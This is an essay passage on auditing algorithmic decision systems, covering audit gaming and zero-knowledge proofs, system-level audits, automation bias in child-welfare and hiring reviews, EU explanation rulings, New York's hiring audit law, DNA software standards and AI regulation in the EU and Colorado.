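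The results from Goyal and colleagues don't refute Casper and colleagues either, because a fairness gap is an average that a moderate number of queries can estimate, while Casper and colleagues are largely concerned with rare failures in large general-purpose models. For decisions about benefits, jobs and health care, they make a stronger case for giving auditors documents than for giving them weights. The fault in the American health score was the choice to predict cost. One line of documentation could reveal that choice, while an auditor who had every weight but didn't know what the score was predicting could easily have missed it.

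Trade secrets are a weaker objection to such access than companies suggest. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors analyze a model without copying it, and secure rooms where auditors can work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site. Financial auditors already see confidential records under contracts and rules that punish leaks.

### When the company shows auditors a different model

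All of these methods depend on the auditor examining the same system the public will face. A company could submit a fair model for the audit and use a more profitable one afterwards, or pass the audit honestly and then retrain the model.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that knows the test cases in advance can choose its training data so that the model does well on those cases and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. Six of nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography were at least partly vulnerable to this.

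Cryptography can prevent the swap, and with the right procedure it can prevent the preparation too:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the company can't feasibly find a different model that matches it.
2. Only then does the auditor draw fresh test cases.
3. The company runs the model and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model passed the test without revealing the weights.
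4. After release, the company attaches a similar proof to each decision, so that an applicant's or regulator's software can confirm that the same model made it.

The company must commit before it sees the cases, because otherwise it can still train for them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the company also commits to its training data and auditors can later request further checks.

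### What the proofs cost

For small models, proofs are already practical. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test on 32,768 real American mortgage applications, divided into 32 batches. The system proved the difference in approval rates between groups in under four seconds per batch, and the combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof that took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The method is fast partly because it uses the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a set of cases.

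Proofs for large language models take much more computation, although the amount is falling. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. Two systems from late 2026 handle larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The figure for FlashProve's running cost comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

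| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights? | No | Yes |
| What one proof covers | A whole reply | By default, one token (a word or part of one) |

Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, enough for a typical résumé and instructions. An employer that screened 10,000 applicants would pay about $640 for a proof of every decision. That is affordable, but Sable suits only models whose weights are public, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal closed weights. The employer would also have to use a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, since ordinary rounding varies between runs. In one test, that version chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time.

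*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes milliseconds and needs less computation than proving the network's whole calculation. It examines only one path through the calculation, so a single check might miss a company's cheating elsewhere.

A proof also covers only the calculation. It cannot show that the inputs were accurate or that staff used the score as the auditor was told they would. The Robodebt scheme could have produced a valid proof for every false debt, because its software applied the averaging formula exactly as officials had specified.

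### What an audit of one component misses

Most audits focus on the model. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon searched 4,259 documents and found only 58 on audits that seriously examined how an AI system's parts work together or fit their surroundings. They cite a survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

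An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows what the narrower approach can miss. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into search terms. Software called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

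Overall, the agency appeared to treat men and women equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlists showed a different pattern when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
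| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing decisions could not have revealed this, because there were no decisions about them to compare. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the data.

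The audit could not establish who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue's maker did not tell the agency or the auditor how the software matches and ranks candidates. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they used these filters. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the gaps may have had legitimate reasons. The gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on the year.

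A code review can be just as incomplete. X, the social network, has published much of the code that chooses which posts people see, and Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version. That version has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked whether each part was still in use. Otherwise, they would have mistaken 36 settings in abandoned code for gaps in the live system.

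They found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not published. The most important was the learned model that predicts how a user will react to each post. The code multiplies those predictions by 30 weights, but X published every weight as zero and sets the real values elsewhere. X's language model, Grok, can also label posts as spam or low quality, but the code does not define either term.

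X's published code could mislead a careful reader about whether X still promotes paying users. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts by users with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those lines no longer run, but the unpublished model still receives each author's checkmark status as a feature and may have learned to favour authors who have one. An auditor could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off, which requires access to the model.

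## Whether human review and legal duties catch errors

An auditor may examine a system only once a year, but the system affects people every day, so most organisations rely on employees to catch mistakes in individual cases. Lawmakers have added duties to explain decisions, commission audits and list systems in public registers, and researchers have now studied the effects of some of the older duties.

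### What reviewers do with a score

A reviewer who accepts whatever the computer suggests is little protection against errors. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Two experiments from 2025 show how strongly a program's advice can sway human judgment. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants with advice from a program. When the program favoured applicants of one race, the participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave a language model's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors received advice with planted errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about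 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound.

Caseworkers doing their normal jobs can err in the opposite direction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that a model had calculated from 460 facts in child-welfare and benefit records. Children who scored 20 had about a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with less than 5% for those who scored below 9.

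The teams discussed each report before looking at the score. If the score matched their judgment, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. They ignored mid-range scores, one of which a caseworker called "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually dismissed it by saying that the model put too much weight on a family's past or lacked information about its current situation. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. Reports with higher scores were no more likely to lead to an investigation.

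Some of the caseworkers' objections were correct, since the model did not use the new report. But the caseworkers knew little about what it did use. Several expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model had no access to them. The transcripts don't show whether the caseworkers were right to keep to their decisions, because that depends on what later happened to the children.

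Larger trials suggest that a score can help. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in which teams could consult a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. They did so in at least 73% of decisions, and children's wellbeing improved. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Decisions about lower-risk children hardly changed. The two decisions that changed in Douglas County also involved high scores, of 16 and 20, so the results there are less different than they seem.

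Better results on average don't show that staff can tell a wrong score from a right one. The best evidence on whether they can comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a silent bug miscalculated some of the inputs to a child-welfare model, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the bug. Unlike participants in a résumé experiment, they could read the family's records for themselves.

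Management also affects how staff use risk assessments. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes a comparison of two states that used the same kind of assessment for child-welfare cases. In one, the legislature had made the assessment compulsory, and staff used it in place of their own judgement. In the other, staff always filled it in but mostly decided without it.

Even a good reviewer leaves many errors in place. Suppose the benefits office's staff clear half of the 9,800 wrong flags and mistakenly clear a fifth of the 1,400 correct ones. That leaves 6,020 flags, of which 1,120 (19%) are right, up from 12.5% before review. The review spares 4,900 wrongly flagged people an investigation, but another 4,900 still face one. The staff also never see the 600 overpaid claims that the model missed, because they look only at flagged claims.

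The office could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them some cases with scores it knows to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

### Human review as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can justify a faulty system by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public would then have a chance to object.

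The Department for Work and Pensions, UnitedHealth and Workday have all answered criticism by saying that people make the decisions. None has published a test of how often those people catch the software's mistakes.

Some of the worst cases suggest that human review helps, and the argument against it doesn't show that it is useless. MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong about twice as often when staff played no part in them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but removing the staff probably led to more errors. Green's proposal fits this evidence better than a simple rule for or against human review, because it would require the agency to find out how much its reviewers help.

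Some laws give organisations a further reason to appoint a reviewer. California's new rules on automated decisions apply only when a business makes an important decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules set no minimum number of errors that the person must catch. A caseworker in Douglas County might meet all three conditions, and so might one of Wilson's participants if an employer had trained them.

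### The right to an explanation

Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted fully automated decisions that have serious effects. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have greatly strengthened that right.

In December 2023 the Court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, applicants might have received no explanation from either, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling did not settle how much the company must disclose, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to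 be provided to data subjects* notes.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

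A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the affected person may see. National law cannot automatically bar access to trade secrets. Houston's teachers had no such way to challenge SAS's claim of secrecy.

The words "actually applied" should also rule out explanations based on a simpler model that only imitates the credit score. But a company can still pick the least embarrassing of several true statements about what would have changed the result.

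An explanation is most useful for errors that the person can recognise, such as somebody else's debt or a crude rule like Robodebt's averaging. It is much less useful for finding bias, because each applicant sees one case and would need to see thousands to notice a pattern. People also have to insist on their right to an explanation. The Austrian customer took a dispute over a phone contract to the data protection authority and then through several courts, and the Court of Justice returned the case to an Austrian court to finish.

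### New York's hiring audits

New York City passed the first law that makes organisations audit commercial software for bias and publish the results, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Since July 2023, an employer that screens applicants with certain automated tools has needed a new independent audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the group's impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. The law requires no particular result, so an employer can legally publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

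Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted one. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the period up to November 2024. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although nearly all use software to handle job applications. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared.

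The published audits show little about how an employer treats its own applicants. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the report a company posts can include few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores show nothing about the tool.

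Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, the true ratio could be quite different. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the limits for each group by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to it:

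lowest possible rate = selected / (applied + missing) = 180 / 600 = 30%

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing) = 380 / 600 = 63%

Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%.

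The audits found possible problems, with 53% reporting at least one ratio below 0.8. But the city has been poor at checking them. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one breach in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

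The law may still have changed what employers do. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter who spends six seconds on each résumé can also be biased, and the law does not require an audit of recruiters.

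### DNA software and a standard that is easy to meet

New York's experience suggests that an audit law needs a detailed standard, but a standard can be too weak. American crime laboratories use statistical software to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture as if they did not. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and a national standard, ASB 018, sets out what the test should cover.

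*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five test reports from four laboratories on STRmix, one of the two leading programs. All five reports could pass as compliant, but they left out much of what the standard was meant to ensure.

The analyst has to tell the program how many people's DNA is in the sample. In two of the reports, the testers used the true number, which they knew because they had mixed the samples themselves, so they did not test the analyst's estimate. In real cases nobody knows the true number. A New York laboratory that did use its analysts' estimates found that they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these errors led the program to miss a person whose DNA was there. The laboratory said that a trained analyst would notice such a result and run the program again, but it did not test this assumption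 about human review, which Green criticises.

The tests were also supposed to establish which kinds of sample the software can't handle, but none of the five reports set such limits. The standard allowed this by using vague terms, such as "address" or "consider", without specifying what laboratories must do.

This could affect trials, because judges rely on such limits and on the standard itself. Some federal courts have excluded DNA results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested. In another case, the court counted compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence. A weak standard can therefore leave a defendant worse off than no standard would.

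Jin and colleagues interpreted the standard as generously as possible to find out what it would allow, so an official inspector might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claimed to follow the standard, and three were written before it existed. The standard advises laboratories to review their older tests and add to them where necessary, but two of the three laboratories with older reports had not added a newer one to the public collection.

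### Duties before a system is used

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to prevent errors before a system reaches the public. Its strictest rules for decisions about people cover "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding who can receive public benefits. Developers must check their training data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The oversight rules mention automation bias. A public body must also assess the effect on people's rights before it starts using such a system. In most of these areas, though, the developer can certify its own compliance without an outside auditor.

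The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but have been delayed to December 2027, according to advice for insurers from Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI. It is too early to say whether the rules prevent errors.

Colorado retreated further, replacing its 2024 law before it took effect. That law would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The replacement mainly requires notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

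Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers software that "materially influences" decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. An organisation must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then have incorrect facts corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the original evidence rather than simply accept the software's output.

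That definition of review is better than most, and its requirement to look at the evidence fits what happened in Allegheny County. But the review happens only if the person asks for it, and nobody can demand that a score be corrected. The law covers benefits but exempts some fraud-prevention technology, so it might not apply to a model like the benefits office's.

It is hard to tell whether software influenced a decision that a person signed. Colorado's draft rules would presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Under the draft rules, a trained reviewer who saw the output but reached the same conclusion independently would be presumed to have been influenced.

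The teams in Douglas County had made up their minds before they saw the score, which supports the Chamber's point. But an outsider could know this only from the recordings. Without a presumption, any employer could say that its recruiters had reached their own view, and a rejected applicant could not prove otherwise. The draft lets organisations rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A firm could easily produce such evidence by having reviewers record a decision before they open the score.

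### Public registers

People can't use these rights if they don't know a system exists. In November 2025 Canada published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. Each one gives details such as the system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but the entries contain little information about how much discretion staff have, what training they receive or how uncertain the results are. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as something that makes decisions people might want to challenge.

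They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, but an internal system can still affect the public. The benefits office's fraud model, for example, would count as internal because only its staff see the scores.

A register can also be incomplete, because agencies usually decide what to put in it. In 2026, the New York state comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number. That number does not show how many tools are missing.

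Registers have still helped people who were already investigating. Much of what outsiders know about the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model comes from its official record, even though 17 fields are redacted.

### Better laws, and what they cost

Defenders of regulation say these results are a reason to write better laws, and many of the failures have obvious remedies. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, including a central website for audits, permanent copies of old audits, a standard format that computers can read, and tests that cover more than sex and race. Jin and colleagues want standards that state the minimum tests and who must do them. They also want people outside the laboratories to help write the standards, because laboratories tend to prefer flexible wording.

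This reply is convincing for New York, where the city could have kept a list of audits and answered its own helpline without new research. It is weaker for human review, because no legal wording can make a tired caseworker notice a wrong score. A law could require evidence that the review works, as Green suggests, but neither the EU's Act nor Colorado's requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

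Businesses object that tougher rules cost too much. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not estimated the cost of its draft rules, and asks for at least a year to comply after the final version appears. Under the draft, a company would have to name each source of the personal data it used, including its suppliers' own sources. If another organisation held the data, the company would have 15 days to tell the person which organisation it was. The Chamber would rather companies named only types of source, such as "public records".

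The state should publish an estimate, and 15 days may be too short for a firm with many suppliers. But a rejected tenant who learns only that the landlord used public records doesn't know which office to ask for a correction. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to name the company that directly supplied the data, would at least tell the tenant whom to contact first.

For public agencies, the main burden of review is staff time. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. At that rate, one person would need 2,240 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to review the benefits office's 11,200 flags. A team like Douglas County's would use several times as many staff hours, because several people attended each meeting. An agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to shorten the reviews. It could instead raise the cut-off so that there are fewer flags to review. The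 higher cut-off in the earlier example would allow about 49 minutes for each flag in the same total time, but the office would miss twice as many overpaid claims.
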